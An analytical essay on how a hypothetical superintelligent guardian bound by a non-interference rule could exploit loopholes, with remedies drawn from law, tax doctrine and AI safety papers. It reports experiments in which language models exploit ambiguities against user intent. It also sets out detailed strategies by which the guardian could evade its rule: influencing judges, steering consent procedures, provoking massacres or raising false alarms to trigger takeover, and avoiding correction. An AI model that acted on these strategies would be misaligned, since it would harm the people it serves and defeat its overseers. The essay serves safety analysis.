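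Adults also expect a loophole to get someone into less trouble than a refusal, but only in minor matters. In *Skirting the Sacred*, Parece, Bridgers and colleagues (2023) gave 360 adults short stories in which someone obeyed a request, refused it or found a loophole in it. Participants rated how much trouble the person would get into, from 0 to 10. Half read harmless stories, such as one about a man who is told not to bounce a ball in the kitchen and moves to the living room, and they rated loopholes 1.1 points below refusal. The other half read stories with a moral wrong, such as one about a man who is told to put back a stolen package and does so, then takes a different one. Their ratings differed by only 0.25 points, too little to distinguish from chance. In a further study, 150 people compared loopholes with refusals directly and did not judge the loopholes to be worse.

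Residents would therefore be unlikely to excuse a forced injection just because the rule's wording allowed it, but they could blame the guardian without finding that it broke the rule. Parece and colleagues describe earlier work by Hannikainen and others in which people blamed someone who kept to the letter of a law but violated its spirit, yet said that person had not broken the law. Residents' blame won't stop the guardian if it has to obey only the official ruling on whether an act breaks the rule.

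In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) tested 14 AI models for the same behaviour. They told each model to comply with a user's request but also to keep as many of some object as possible. The user then asked for "some" of them. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B gave away exactly one in 318 of 480 trials (66%), and did so just as often when it had 10,000 of the object. When the researchers asked it separately what the user wanted, it answered "more than one" every time. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash also exploited the loophole, while the Qwen and DeepSeek models tended to give more than one.

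Another test used rules of the form "A and B or C", whose meaning depends on how the reader groups the words. In one card game, a player earns 10 points if the card is diamond-shaped and has a white background or has a letter H, and 90 points otherwise. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, holding a black heart-shaped card with an H, first worked out that it had earned 10 points, then looked for another reading and claimed 90. Choi and colleagues paired each rule with a copy in which the points were swapped, so a model that always grouped the words the same way would average 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. A higher score meant that the model was switching to whichever reading gave it more points. Claude scored highest among the commercial models in this game, but still far below 100.

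A version about tax law is harder to interpret because several of the largest models usually answered that the government would prefer people to pay less. Some cited the Laffer curve, the idea that high tax rates can reduce revenue. A model that believed this was not clearly going against the government's wishes when it chose the lower rate. The researchers also tested the models on 36 stories written for the studies of people. Unlike people, the models did not consistently treat a boss's request differently from a subordinate's.

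All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier. The researchers gave them the conflicting goal, so the results don't show how often models look for loopholes without such a goal. The models' written reasoning also may not accurately describe how they reached their answers. Still, Llama correctly interpreted what the user meant and gave away one object anyway. Teaching a guardian the rule's intended meaning would therefore not be enough unless it also had a reason to act on that knowledge.

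### When the guardian's model of the world changes

A rule can also lose its meaning because the guardian learns something. De Blanc (2011) raises this worry in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He considers an agent whose programmers define its goal using its ontology, the states and objects in its model of the world. Suppose the goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, which the programmers define by the movement of atoms. The agent then replaces classical physics with quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model at all. It has to translate its goal into the terms of its new model before it can plan, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis.

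Suppose W scores plans by whether they push anything through a resident's skin, and the guardian adopts a model made up of physical fields, with no item called "skin". W(p) then has no value for any plan p. If the guardian treats a missing value as permission, the rule no longer restricts it. Treating a missing value as a prohibition would rule out every plan, including those for keeping the waterworks running.

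De Blanc tries to solve this with a function φ that converts each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one. If U is the original goal, the agent pursues U(φ(s)), and a guardian could apply W to translated states in the same way. He chooses φ, and a second function that translates back, so that each model can simulate the other as accurately as possible. For example, the agent should be able to predict the result of an action by translating its situation into the old model, working out what happens there and translating the answer back. The best pair of functions minimizes the total Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another.

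He tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares, then discovers it has five. In the best of ten runs, the new right-hand end corresponded to the old one with near-certainty, so the agent still went to the right-hand end. The new middle square corresponded about equally to the two old middle squares.

That split is harmless in the corridor because neither middle square matters to the goal. A similar split would matter if the translation counted someone as half a resident. The search also stopped at several different solutions, even with so few squares. A model of a million people might have many translations that fit about equally well, and a guardian free to choose among them would favour one that counted fewer of its plans as interference. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it requires too much computation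 for large ontologies.

But a new model doesn't have to replace the old one for every purpose. Physicists who accept quantum mechanics can still recognize a person, and the guardian could keep an everyday model of people just for testing its plans. The danger seems greatest for rules that rely on a technical definition tied to one model. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Lakin suggests Critch's boundaries have this weakness. He thinks other agents count as sovereign from your point of view only to the extent that you lack information about what goes on inside them. If you could scan someone's brain in detail and simulate it, the idea of a boundary would no longer apply.

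In the same exchange, Dalrymple proposes using boundaries to identify the humans and then treating them as players in a cooperative game. The AI would have to treat them this way even if it understood them so well that it would more naturally class them as non-player characters, the scripted figures in a video game. Their status would then not depend on how unpredictable they are, but Dalrymple says he has not thought much about the idea.

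### New kinds of resident

The residents may change until the rule's original wording no longer fits them. A commenter on the exchange between Lakin and Dalrymple asks when a fetus gets a boundary of its own, and whether euthanasia always violates one. The commenter expects that in some cases several boundaries would work and people would have to choose one by preference, as they already do with property and local government.

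Suppose a thousand residents become uploads, which are scans of human brains run as computer programs. If "resident" means a living human organism, the rule no longer protects them, and the guardian may alter their habits to make them last longer. If "resident" includes uploads, the guardian could find one who favours the treatment and, with her permission, make two million copies of her, who would outvote the original million residents by two to one.

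The guardian might also run a fertility clinic that edits embryos so that children are born with the treatment's effects. If the domain has 10,000 births a year and every parent uses the clinic, the guardian gains 100,000 life-years each year and reaches nearly everyone within a century. Dalrymple wrote of defending the boundaries of existing beings, and these children did not exist when the clinic made its changes. Parents who were not told about the changes could object only if the rule protects people's choices about their children as well as their own bodies.

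### Courts, consent forms and amendments

The drafters could have an independent body decide such cases. If a court of nine judges issued a single reading that the guardian had to apply to all its plans, the guardian could no longer switch between readings. The judges could then decide how the rule applies to uploads when the first ones appear.

However, this gives the guardian a much stronger incentive to influence the judges than to influence anyone else. It gains ten life-years by changing one resident's mind, but 10 million, or two million per judge, if five judges rule that a painless injection is not interference. Judges are usually protected against bribery and dismissal, but an AI that can out-argue champion debaters could persuade them without bribes.

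The guardian might gain influence over the court without arguing. Suppose the judges come from outside the domain and serve for life. Half of those appointed accept the treatment and favour its wider use, and they serve for 30 years on average, compared with 20 for the rest. In the long run, each seat has a 60% chance of being held by a judge who accepted. If the seats are independent, the chance that these judges form a majority rises from 50% to 73%. Fixed terms would remove this effect, but the drafters would have to anticipate it.

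The guardian could also try to change the procedure for consent. Suppose the rule permits treatment with consent, and a health office decides what counts as consent. If the office starts to presume that people consent unless they return a form, and 30% of residents never return it, the guardian may treat 300,000 people and gain 3 million life-years. It only has to persuade the few officials who design the form. The guardian may gain just as much by keeping a word vague, for instance by opposing an amendment that would add uploads to the definition of a resident.

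The drafters could bar the guardian from all contact with the court, the health office and the legislature. But the judges would then have to rule on technical plans without hearing from the one party that understands them. If the judges relied on other AIs to explain the plans, the guardian would have a reason to influence those AIs.

### Fixing the meaning

Another reply is to ensure that the guardian gains nothing from a change in the rule's meaning. Everitt and colleagues examine an idea that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed for machines that can rewrite their own code, including their reward function. Such a machine evaluates all its plans with its present reward function, even if it expects to have a different one later.

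The same idea can apply to a rule. Let r_k be the reading in force today. An ordinary guardian tests each action against the reading that will be in force when it acts, so it may win over the court and then inject everyone. The alternative guardian tests its whole plan against today's reading and requires

W(p; r_k) = 0.

The injections count as interference today, so the plan fails even if the court is certain to approve them next year.

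Everitt and colleagues illustrate the idea with a small grid world. An agent is meant to collect diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. It can visit a user, who corrects the mistake, or step on squares that alter the reward function directly. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent alters the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. An agent that judges its plans by its present function has no reason to alter it, but may still avoid correction. If it takes into account that a correction would make it stop collecting rocks, it avoids the user and keeps collecting them. If it plans as though its present function would guide all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid the user, so it receives the correction and collects diamonds.

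The people writing a non-interference rule would probably want a guardian that ignores future changes in this way, because otherwise it would resist patches. But such a guardian would also do nothing to protect a good reading of the rule from an accidental change.

The guarantee also depends on the reward function being private, meaning that it affects the world only through what the agent does. The meaning of a public rule isn't private, since residents respond to it. For example, a guardian might seek a stricter ruling because residents who felt safer would trust its medical advice and ask for the treatment. The guardian would then gain from changing the rule's meaning, even though it tested every plan against the current one.

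A stronger version fixes the meaning permanently at the date of signing. Lobbying is then pointless because no later court can loosen the rule, but no later court can extend it either. In 1928 the US Supreme Court decided that federal agents who had tapped telephone wires outside a suspect's property had not carried out a "search" under the Fourth Amendment, which dates from 1791, because they had not entered his home or taken any physical object. The Court abandoned this approach in 1967. If the 1928 reading had been permanent, tapping a phone from the street would still not count as a search. Fixed meanings can also forbid too much. If consent meant a handwritten signature when the rule was signed, an upload could never consent to a repair.

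Everitt and colleagues also consider learning methods that would let the meaning develop without letting the agent steer it. In one, the agent uses the reward function it would have ended up with if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. The guardian would apply the ruling that the court would have made if the guardian had never tried to influence it. A court could then extend the rule to uploads, and the guardian would gain nothing by lobbying. But if judges changed their minds because of something the guardian had actually done, the guardian might ignore the new ruling, since they would not have made it otherwise. A patch written in response to the airborne release could fail for this reason.

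Alternatively, the guardian could treat each ruling as evidence of what the rule was intended to mean. It would then have no reason to corrupt the evidence, but it might seek more of it. Everitt and colleagues mention that an agent might forcefully interrogate its user. The designers would also have to specify how rulings relate to the intended meaning. If they got this wrong, the guardian might dismiss a correct ruling as uninformative. As a precaution, they could build a guardian that ignores future changes to its learning process when it plans, so that it would not resist if people replaced the process.

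### Drift through small precedents

A court can move a long way in small steps even if no one puts pressure on it. Suppose the judges score intrusions from 0 to 100. The people who wrote the rule would have allowed anything up to 5, and a forced injection scores 80. If each ruling can permit something up to 3 points worse than the last, the court can get from 5 to 80 in 25 rulings. It might start with a health leaflet, go on to free check-ups and vitamins in the water supply, and eventually allow the treatment in the water supply, with bottled water for anyone who objects. If the judges instead allowed up to 3 points more than the original limit in every case, they would never permit anything above 8.

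Suppose a court's mistakes are equally likely in both directions, so that each ruling has an even chance of raising or lowering the limit by 3 points and the effect averages out to no change. But a guardian that brings cases only when it expects to win, and is right 75% of the time, raises the limit by an average of 1.5 points per ruling, so it needs about 50 rulings to reach 80. The legal scholar Marc Galanter described this advantage in 1974, explaining that organizations that go to court often can settle the cases they expect to lose and fight the ones likely to produce a favourable rule.

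A guardian that tested its plans against today's reading of the rule would usually have no reason to do this. The limit could still rise without its help. Residents who had grown up with vitamins in the water might see little harm in the next addition, and the guardian would then act on the new reading.

Even if the guardian were barred from bringing cases, it could still select them, because disputes arise from what it does. It could try many slightly doubtful actions and abandon those it seemed likely to lose over in court. The drafters could make each ruling lapse after ten years unless new judges reached the same result from the original text. This would make a chain of 25 small steps much harder to complete, but uploads would have to argue every ten years that they still counted as residents.

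## Bringing about the conditions of an exception

The rule in the invented case forbids the guardian from interfering with the residents, except to stop a mass killing or the building of a rival AI. Even if a court has settled what each of those words means and the guardian cannot change the court's mind, the guardian can still influence whether the conditions for an exception arise.

States are already subject to a similar rule. *The Moral Basis of Humanitarian Intervention* (Nardin, 2000) explains that people usually discuss humanitarian intervention as an exception to the principle of non-intervention. The history of wars and rescues therefore offers some evidence about how exceptions work in practice.

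### What an emergency is worth to the guardian

Suppose that the exception, once triggered, lets the guardian take control of the domain, and that it can treat everyone while it is in control. Let G be what it gains by taking over and L what the emergency costs it. If a permitted act raises the probability of the trigger by d and costs c, the guardian comes out ahead whenever

d × (G − L) > c.

Assume that all other routes to treating the residents are closed. A massacre kills 10,000 people before the guardian can stop it, and each of them would have lived another 40 years, so L is 400,000 life-years. Taking over lets the guardian treat everyone, so G is 10 million. (The dead can't benefit from the treatment, which would reduce G by 100,000, but this hardly affects the result.) Raising the risk of a massacre from 1% to 5% is then worth

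0.04 × 9.6 million = 384,000 life-years.

The guardian still gains from provocation even though it counts every death as a loss. It would give up 1,000 life-years to raise the risk of a massacre by little more than a hundredth of a percentage point, a change no investigator could detect. The massacre would have to kill 200,000 residents, a fifth of the population, for the loss of 8 million life-years to cancel out the gain from treating the survivors.

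Closing other loopholes makes the exception more valuable to the guardian. If the guardian could still run the broadcast campaign, worth 7 million life-years, taking over would add only 3 million more, and the same provocation would be worth 104,000 life-years. Banning the campaign therefore more than triples the guardian's incentive to bring about a massacre.

### Provocation, silence and false alarms

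The guardian may not kill anyone, but it can use permitted means to make it more likely that others will. For example, it could sell rifles at the market price to a dealer outside the domain, knowing that the rifles will reach one side of a feud inside it.

The guardian could also stay silent. Suppose the risk is already 5% and a warning to the police would reduce it to 1%. The rule allows the warning but doesn't require it, and by sending it the guardian would lose the same 384,000 life-years that it gains by provocation in the first example. Silence and provocation therefore have the same value in the guardian's calculation, though most people consider causing a massacre much worse than failing to prevent one.

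A false alarm may be even better for the guardian, because nobody has to die. Suppose the exception applies once a panel of experts puts the chance of a massacre at 30% or more, and the chance is really 1%. If the panel reasons correctly and knows how the guardian chose what to investigate, its estimate must average 1%, so the chance that it ever reaches 30% is at most 1/30, or 3.3%. The guardian could approach this limit with an inquiry that raises the alarm for every real plot and for a carefully chosen share of harmless quarrels. It would then take control more than three times as often as massacres would have occurred, without lying. If the panel didn't know how the guardian had selected the evidence, this limit would not apply.

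Armies have staged emergencies for similar reasons. In 1931 Japan's Kwantung Army guarded a Japanese-controlled railway in Manchuria, in north-eastern China. On 18 September officers of this army set off a small explosion beside the track near the city of Mukden and blamed Chinese soldiers. The damage was so slight that a train passed over it soon afterwards. The army seized Mukden overnight and occupied most of Manchuria within five months. A League of Nations commission concluded that the army's operations that night were not legitimate self-defence, but its report appeared more than a year after the explosion, by which time Japan had set up a puppet state.

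### Weak rivals

The exception for rival AIs works in the same way, except that a rival may be a danger to the guardian itself. Suppose a rival that got away would kill all the residents, at a cost of 40 million life-years, and let r be the chance that the guardian fails to stop it. In millions of life-years, the trigger is then worth

10 × (1 − r) − 40 × r = 10 − 50r.

This is 9.5 million if r is 1%, and zero if r is 20%. The guardian therefore has no reason to encourage a rival that might well defeat it. It would prefer a project that meets the definition of a rival AI but is easy for it to shut down.

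The superintelligence could bring about the conditions of an exception by selling computer chips to a university whose research is close to the forbidden threshold, or by not telling the researchers how close they are. It could also make the residents nervous with lawful manoeuvres near the border until they started building an AI to protect themselves. It would probably know better than anyone whether a given system could become a rival, so people would find its warnings hard to check.

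This kind of emergency may also never end. A massacre ends when the killers lose their weapons, but people who have learned how to build a rival AI keep that knowledge, and a guardian could cite it as a reason to stay.

### Residents who hope for a rescue

An exception can also lead to emergencies without any effort by the guardian, because residents who want it to intervene may bring them about. Kuperman (2008) argues in *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention* that this has happened between states. Moral hazard is an insurance term for the way protection against a loss can encourage people to risk it. A driver with theft insurance may park somewhere cheaper and less secure, or even arrange to have the car stolen if the policy pays more than the car is worth.

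Kuperman points out that states often commit mass killings in retaliation for a rebellion. He cites a count by Barbara Harff and Ted Gurr, in which the victims' group had challenged the state's authority in at least 30 of 44 episodes between 1943 and 1988, though he notes that another scholar disputes this interpretation. If a group expects foreign powers to rescue it, rebellion looks less dangerous and more likely to succeed. Some leaders then take up arms although they know they can't protect their own people. Others attack officials to provoke the state into retaliating against civilians, so that outsiders will intervene. The rescue often comes too late. He concludes that the expectation of intervention causes some killings that would not otherwise occur, and considers Bosnia and Kosovo two such cases.

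In the invented case, residents who wanted the treatment for everyone, or who wanted their opponents out of office, might exaggerate a threat or provoke an attack on their own neighbourhood to bring the guardian in. They would only need to believe that the guardian comes when people call.

The thesis has critics. Bílková warns in *Some Caution, Please* against adopting the concept hastily, because insurance and intervention differ in important ways. Bellamy and Williams (2012), in *On the limits of moral hazard*, examine it in relation to armed conflict and mass atrocities, including in Darfur. The number of armed conflicts worldwide fell between the early 1990s and the mid-2000s, while interventions were common, which is hard to reconcile with a large effect. But so much else changed after the Cold War that a small one is still possible. Kuperman himself accepts that interventions have saved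 thousands of lives and may have deterred other killings. He also reports that only 22 of 268 disadvantaged groups were in serious armed rebellion in 1995, so the hope of rescue doesn't lead most of them to rebel.

Kydd and Straus (2013) formally modeled this disagreement in *The Road to Hell?*. Supporters of intervention expect a credible threat to deter would-be killers, while critics expect it to encourage rebellion by strengthening weak minorities and reducing their losses in a war. Both effects could occur in the protected domain, and their relative size would depend on who lives there. But deterrence works only if would-be killers expect the guardian to intervene, and a guardian that gains from emergencies has a reason to seem slow or undecided.

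*Mitigating the Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention* (Kuperman, 2007) compares the promise of intervention to a social insurance policy whose payout can include military force. An insurance company loses money when it pays a claim, so it employs investigators to catch fraud. The guardian would instead benefit each time it answered a call for help, so it would have little reason to check whether the call was genuine.

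### Denying the exception to whoever caused the emergency

Under international law, a state may sometimes break an obligation if this is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, but not if it has contributed to the situation. This rule, known as necessity, is in Article 25 of the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission (2007), a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. The Commission worded the article as a prohibition with narrow exceptions because it feared abuse. Its classic example of abuse is Germany's claim in 1914 that necessity justified occupying Belgium and Luxembourg.

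The International Court of Justice applied this condition to Hungary in 1997. Hungary had abandoned its part of a joint dam project on the Danube and argued that it had to do so to prevent environmental damage. The Court held that Hungary could not rely on necessity, because it had "helped, by act or omission to bring about" the situation. A similar clause for the guardian would therefore apply if it had helped bring about the situation by staying silent, as well as if it had provoked it.

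According to the International Law Commission, the contribution has to be substantial and not merely incidental or peripheral. Suppose the guardian raises the risk from 1% to 5% through 50 small acts, each adding 0.08 percentage points. Each act accounts for only 1.6% of the final risk, though together they account for 80%. The drafters could deny the exception after any contribution, however small. *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense* (Robinson, 1985) describes American states with criminal laws like this. Under such a law, a camper whose faulty exhaust started a forest fire could not claim necessity as a justification for burning a strip of land to stop it. A guardian that had traded with the domain for decades would have contributed in some way to almost any conflict there, so a clause this strict would amount to having no exception.

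A more serious problem is that the clause punishes the wrong people. Robinson imagines a man who sets a fire that threatens a town so that he has an excuse to burn his enemy's farm as a firebreak. If the law denies him the excuse, he has less reason to save the town once the fire is burning, and the farm's owner may lawfully stop him from trying. He would also be committing a crime by doing the same work that a neighbour beside him on the firebreak could do legally.

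Suppose that 50,000 residents would die if nobody stopped the killers, compared with 10,000 if the guardian intervenes. A guardian that loses the exception has to let the other 40,000 die. This would cost it 2 million life-years in all, so the prospect does discourage provocation. If q is the chance that a court discovers the guardian's part in time, the trigger is worth

(1 − q) × 9.6 million − q × 2 million.

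This is positive unless q is above 83%. With a 75% chance of discovery, provocation is still worth 36,000 life-years. A guardian that applied the clause to its own plans would always know what it had done, but it could still look for acts that the clause doesn't count as contributions.

Robinson would let the man burn the firebreak but punish him for starting the original fire so that he could. Christopher (2017), in *Exculpation as Inculpation*, reports that most criminal theorists favour this solution, although the law usually denies the defence. Alexander (2011), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense*, sees no theoretical difficulty, since a person can be guilty of what he did earlier and innocent of what he does now. The principle also covers silence and false evidence. Robinson would hold an epileptic responsible for injuring people during a seizure if he had skipped his medicine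 knowing the risk. He also cites a Colorado law that treats perjury as murder if the liar meant to get an innocent person executed.

For the guardian, this would mean leaving the exception in force, so that it could still stop a massacre, but counting any act that makes the trigger more likely as interference. Almost everything the guardian sells or says changes the risk slightly, so the drafters would need an allowance. If they allowed 0.1 percentage points per act, each act could be worth 9,600 life-years, and forty of them would raise the risk by the full 4 points. A limit on the total would prevent this, provided someone could work out how much all the guardian's acts together had changed the risk of a massacre. Robinson could judge a person by his intentions, though he admits that even those are difficult to prove.

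### Making the guardian indifferent to the trigger

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes ways to remove an agent's interest in whether some event occurs, using the example of a robot at a concert. The robot is supposed to give wristbands at the entrance to people who seem old enough to drink, and later it serves drinks to anyone wearing one. Staff check 1% of the audience and penalize the robot for mistakes. If it aims to do well at both jobs, it gives everyone a wristband, because each wristband means another drink it can serve. This scores an average of 0.99 points per person, compared with about 0.5 for handing out wristbands properly.

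The remedy is a correction to the agent's score that cancels what it stands to gain from the event. In the guardian's case, the trigger is worth 9.6 million life-years and its absence is worth nothing, so the simplest correction subtracts 9.6 million whenever the trigger occurs. Raising the risk by 4 points is then worth

0.04 × (9.6 million − 9.6 million) = 0.

However, the guardian also assigns no value to reducing the risk by 4 points. It wouldn't give up a single life-year to warn the police about a massacre it foresaw, because the correction removes both its concern for the victims and its interest in taking over.

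Armstrong and O'Rourke's own formula can avoid this flaw if the drafters apply it carefully. They consider an agent that switches from one goal, R, to another, R′, and add the correction

C = V*(R) − V(R′).

Just after the switch, the agent evaluates V*(R), the best score it could have expected from then on under the old goal, and V(R′), the score it now expects under the new one. For the guardian, the switch happens when the rule is lifted, after the killing has begun. If the rule had stayed in force, the guardian would have expected to lose 2 million life-years while 50,000 people died. With the rule lifted, it expects to gain 9.6 million. The correction is therefore −11.6 million, which brings the trigger's total value to −2 million. With this correction, raising the risk by 4 points lowers the guardian's expected score by 80,000 life-years, and reducing the risk by 4 points raises it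 by the same amount.

This version cancels the benefit of the exception but not the harm of the massacre. But the paper proves that, before the switch, the agent acts exactly as if its old goal would last. The guardian would therefore plan as though the exception didn't exist. It would have no reason to keep rescue vehicles near the border, and more people would die before it arrived. The proof also assumes that the agent has an accurate model of the world, whereas the guardian would have to estimate how many people would have died if it had done nothing. Armstrong and O'Rourke add that the correction isn't stable, because an agent would lose nothing by deleting it.

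They also consider basing the robot's rewards on whether a customer would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked identity cards. Similarly, the exception could apply only to a massacre that would have happened if the guardian had followed some default policy. If the default is to do nothing, a massacre that the guardian provoked doesn't count, but one that it failed to prevent does. If the default is to send every warning the rule allows, neither counts. In both versions, though, the guardian has to stand by during a massacre it was responsible for, even if only through carelessness.

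None of these corrections limits what the guardian does once the rule no longer applies. When a massacre occurs that nobody provoked, the guardian still takes over and treats everyone.

### An outside body and a limited mandate

The drafters could let an independent council declare the emergency instead of the guardian. The International Law Commission likewise holds that a state is not the sole judge of its own necessity and that the peril must be objectively established. But the guardian would then have a reason to influence the council, as it would with a court that interprets the rule.

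The council also needs time to deliberate. If the killers murder 1,000 people a day, their victims lose 40,000 life-years for each day it takes. The council could save time by acting on predictions, but it would then rely on the kind of evidence that the guardian can select. The killers may adapt too. Kuperman observes that governments facing a possible intervention sometimes keep their violence just below the level that would provoke one, and sometimes kill faster to finish before anyone arrives.

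One of Armstrong and O'Rourke's methods could make the guardian's reports more honest. In a version of the concert example, the robot's rewards count only for customers whom the staff happen to check, so it behaves as if they will check everyone. If the guardian's gains counted only in emergencies that inspectors picked at random to investigate fully, it would act as if they would investigate every emergency. This works only if the guardian can't influence which emergencies they pick or what they find.

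Limiting what the guardian may do inside the domain reduces the incentive more directly. If it may disarm the killers and care for the wounded but must then leave, without treating anyone who refuses, G is zero. A massacre that kills 10,000 people is then a net loss of 400,000 life-years for the guardian, and raising the risk of one by 4 percentage points is an expected loss of 16,000. The guardian therefore wants to prevent massacres and is still willing to prepare for them, whereas neither form of the correction achieves both.

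The limit has to hold almost completely, however. If the guardian could use the emergency to treat more than 4% of the residents, or 40,000 people, it would again gain more than it lost by provoking one. It might persuade grateful survivors to accept the treatment, include it in their emergency care, or argue that it can't safely leave until a friendlier government is in office. The Commission's commentary says that necessity covers only strictly necessary conduct and that the original obligation revives as soon as the necessity ends, but someone still has to decide when it has ended.

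The 2011 intervention in Libya shows how hard it can be to hold an intervention to its purpose. In March of that year, the UN Security Council authorized "all necessary means" to protect Libyan civilians. The New Lines Institute's *The Responsibility to Protect and the New Moral Minimum* points out that no massacre had yet occurred on the scale traditionally required for intervention, so the Council was acting on a prediction. The Belfer Center's *Lessons from Libya* (2013) argues that NATO then aimed mainly to overthrow Muammar al-Qaddafi's regime, even if that meant more harm to Libyans, and made the war about six times as long. Supporters of the intervention reply that it prevented a massacre in Benghazi. Even if it did, the Council had authorized the protection of civilians, and the campaign ended with a change of government.

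### A rule with no exceptions

The drafters could instead leave out the exceptions, as Özkural did. The guardian would then gain nothing from a massacre, and residents would gain nothing by staging one to make it intervene. But the guardian also could not step in when a massacre happened.

| Rule | Chance of a massacre | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception, and the guardian does not provoke | 1% | 10,000 | 100 |
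| Exception, and the guardian provokes | 5% | 10,000 | 500 |
| No exception | 1% | 50,000 | 500 |

With these numbers, an exception saves lives only if the risk stays below 5% despite the guardian's scheming. At 5% it saves nobody, and the residents also face a 5% chance that the guardian will take over and treat them by force. But without an exception, the killers have no reason to fear the guardian. If this doubled the risk to 2%, expected deaths under the last rule would rise to 1,000, and even an exception that the guardian abused would save lives.

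Exceptions can also work as intended. The International Law Commission describes the wreck of the oil tanker *Torrey Canyon* off Cornwall in 1967. After other remedies failed, Britain bombed the ship outside its territorial waters to burn the remaining oil, and no state protested. Britain hadn't caused the wreck, and all it gained from the bombing was a cleaner coast. The guardian, however, gains from the intervention itself, which suggests that exceptions are safest when whoever uses them has nothing to gain beyond preventing harm.

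The residents could therefore forbid the guardian to intervene and rely on their own police or on human peacekeepers. Peacekeepers were not enough in Rwanda in 1994. The small force left in the country had only a minimal effect on a genocide that killed hundreds of thousands, according to Lupel and Verdeja's *Responding to Genocide*. The Toda Peace Institute's *Reflections on R2P as a New Normative Settling Point* describes the later "responsibility to protect" doctrine as a compromise between the failure in Rwanda and NATO's intervention in Kosovo in 1999 on its own authority.

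The case for an exception is even stronger for rival AIs, because human police probably could not stop a rival superintelligence. If there were a 1% chance of a rival that would kill all one million residents, a rule without this exception would result in 10,000 expected deaths, twenty times as many as a rule without the exception for massacres. The drafters might reasonably drop the exception for massacres but keep this one, and allow the guardian only to dismantle the rival.

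## Whether a better-written rule can close the gap

A limit on persuasion, a fixed meaning for "resident" and a narrow mandate in emergencies each deal with one way around the rule. The drafters might do better with a different kind of rule. They could use examples to teach the guardian what is banned, list what it may do and forbid everything else, leave judges to apply a broad standard, or demand a proof that each plan complies. Any of these can close loopholes simply by forbidding more, so a comparison of them has to count the flood warnings and medicines that the residents would lose.

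### Learning the ban from examples

Stuart Armstrong suggested that a machine could work out a general ban by treating patches as examples, such as separate bans on breaking white, blue and red vases. Even the ban on breaking white vases needs some learning, because the machine has to recognize a white vase in any room and any light. He hoped that a machine with enough varied examples might infer bans nobody had written down, such as one on imprisoning small children, but left open whether this would work.

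Statistical learning theory shows how far examples can go. Suppose the true ban is one of 2^100 that the guardian could learn, and people show it 10,000 plans picked at random, each correctly marked as interference or not. If it finds a ban that fits all of them, then with 99% confidence that ban misjudges at most

(ln 2^100 + ln 100) / 10,000 ≈ 0.74%

of plans picked in the same way. But the guardian doesn't pick its plans at random, and among a million plans this error rate leaves it up to 7,400 mistakes to choose from.

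The examples used to patch the rule may also fit a rule that nobody intended. People have only patched the rule against plans they noticed and disliked, so the patches fit "don't do what people will notice and dislike" as well as they fit "don't interfere". A guardian that learned the unintended rule would hide its plans.

A cautious guardian could consider every ban that fits the examples it has seen and carry out a plan only if all of those bans permit it. It would never use a loophole, provided the intended ban was among those it could learn. But after seeing patches against the injection, the airborne release and the broadcast campaign, it couldn't tell whether the rule's writers object to unwanted treatment or to anything that crosses the border, including radio signals, so it wouldn't send a flood warning. The writers would also have to supply examples of acceptable plans, at least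 one for each kind of help they want.

### Listing what the guardian may do

A whitelist is a list of approved actions, and the guardian may do nothing else. If the drafters forget about airborne substances, a list of bans lets the guardian release one, while a whitelist still forbids it because nobody approved it. This is a large advantage against the kinds of plans that no human has imagined.

However, the drafters approve actions one at a time, and the guardian combines them. With 50 approved actions and 20 steps, there are about 10^34 possible sequences. If the list includes selling food cheaply, changing a price and withdrawing a product, the guardian can combine these to close the domain's farms and then make food expensive for anyone who refuses the treatment. Similarly, some organizations let their computers run only approved programs, and intruders respond by misusing those programs,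 such as the administration tools that come with Windows, a technique known as "living off the land".

The entries on a whitelist also have unclear limits. The US Constitution gives Congress a list of powers, including the power to regulate commerce among the states. In 1942 the Supreme Court held that this power covered wheat a farmer grew to feed his own animals, because many farmers doing the same would affect the national market. A guardian with permission to "provide medical information" could stretch that permission in the same way.

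A whitelist delays help to the residents whenever something unexpected happens. If a new disease kills 100 people a day and it takes ten days to add its cure to the list, 1,000 people die waiting. The drafters could avoid this with a broad entry such as "provide medicine in an epidemic", but the guardian would then have a reason to influence what counts as an epidemic.

### Broad standards and anti-avoidance law

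Tax authorities have long dealt with people who obey only the letter of a rule, and several countries have added a general standard to their detailed tax laws. Under the UK's general anti-abuse rule, in force since 2013, the authorities can cancel the tax advantage of an arrangement that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" in relation to the tax law concerned. Signs of abuse include contrived steps and an intention to exploit the law's shortcomings. American courts developed a similar principle, the economic substance doctrine, which Congress wrote into the tax code in 2010. Where it applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from its effect on federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving that tax.

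A standard like this would catch the airborne release even if the drafters had never thought of aerosols, since drugging people from across a border is plainly a contrived way to treat those who have refused. It would do less to stop the guardian from buying the ingredient in the residents' heart medicine, since supplying its factory is a substantial purpose. The British test is lenient in a different way, because an arrangement survives if people could reasonably hold that it was reasonable, even if others disagree. Parliament wanted to leave ordinary tax planning alone, but under the same test a persuasive guardian could find a respectable defence for many plans.

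Tax law can also work when it is applied late. The panel that advises on the British rule published its first opinion in 2017, four years after the rule came into force, on a scheme for rewarding employees with gold bullion. The authorities can still collect the tax years later, but nobody can undo an injection. The judges of a non-interference rule would therefore have to decide before the guardian acted, relying largely on the guardian's own description of the plan. The guardian would then be searching for plans that the judges would approve, and W(p) would be only as good as their judgement.

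Advance rulings are also too slow for flood warnings, and a guardian that had to guess what a vague standard allowed might stay silent to be safe. The drafters could put warnings and other urgent actions on a short whitelist and apply the standard to everything else. This would restore most of the urgent help but leave those few actions open to misuse.

### Why contracts have gaps, and who fills them

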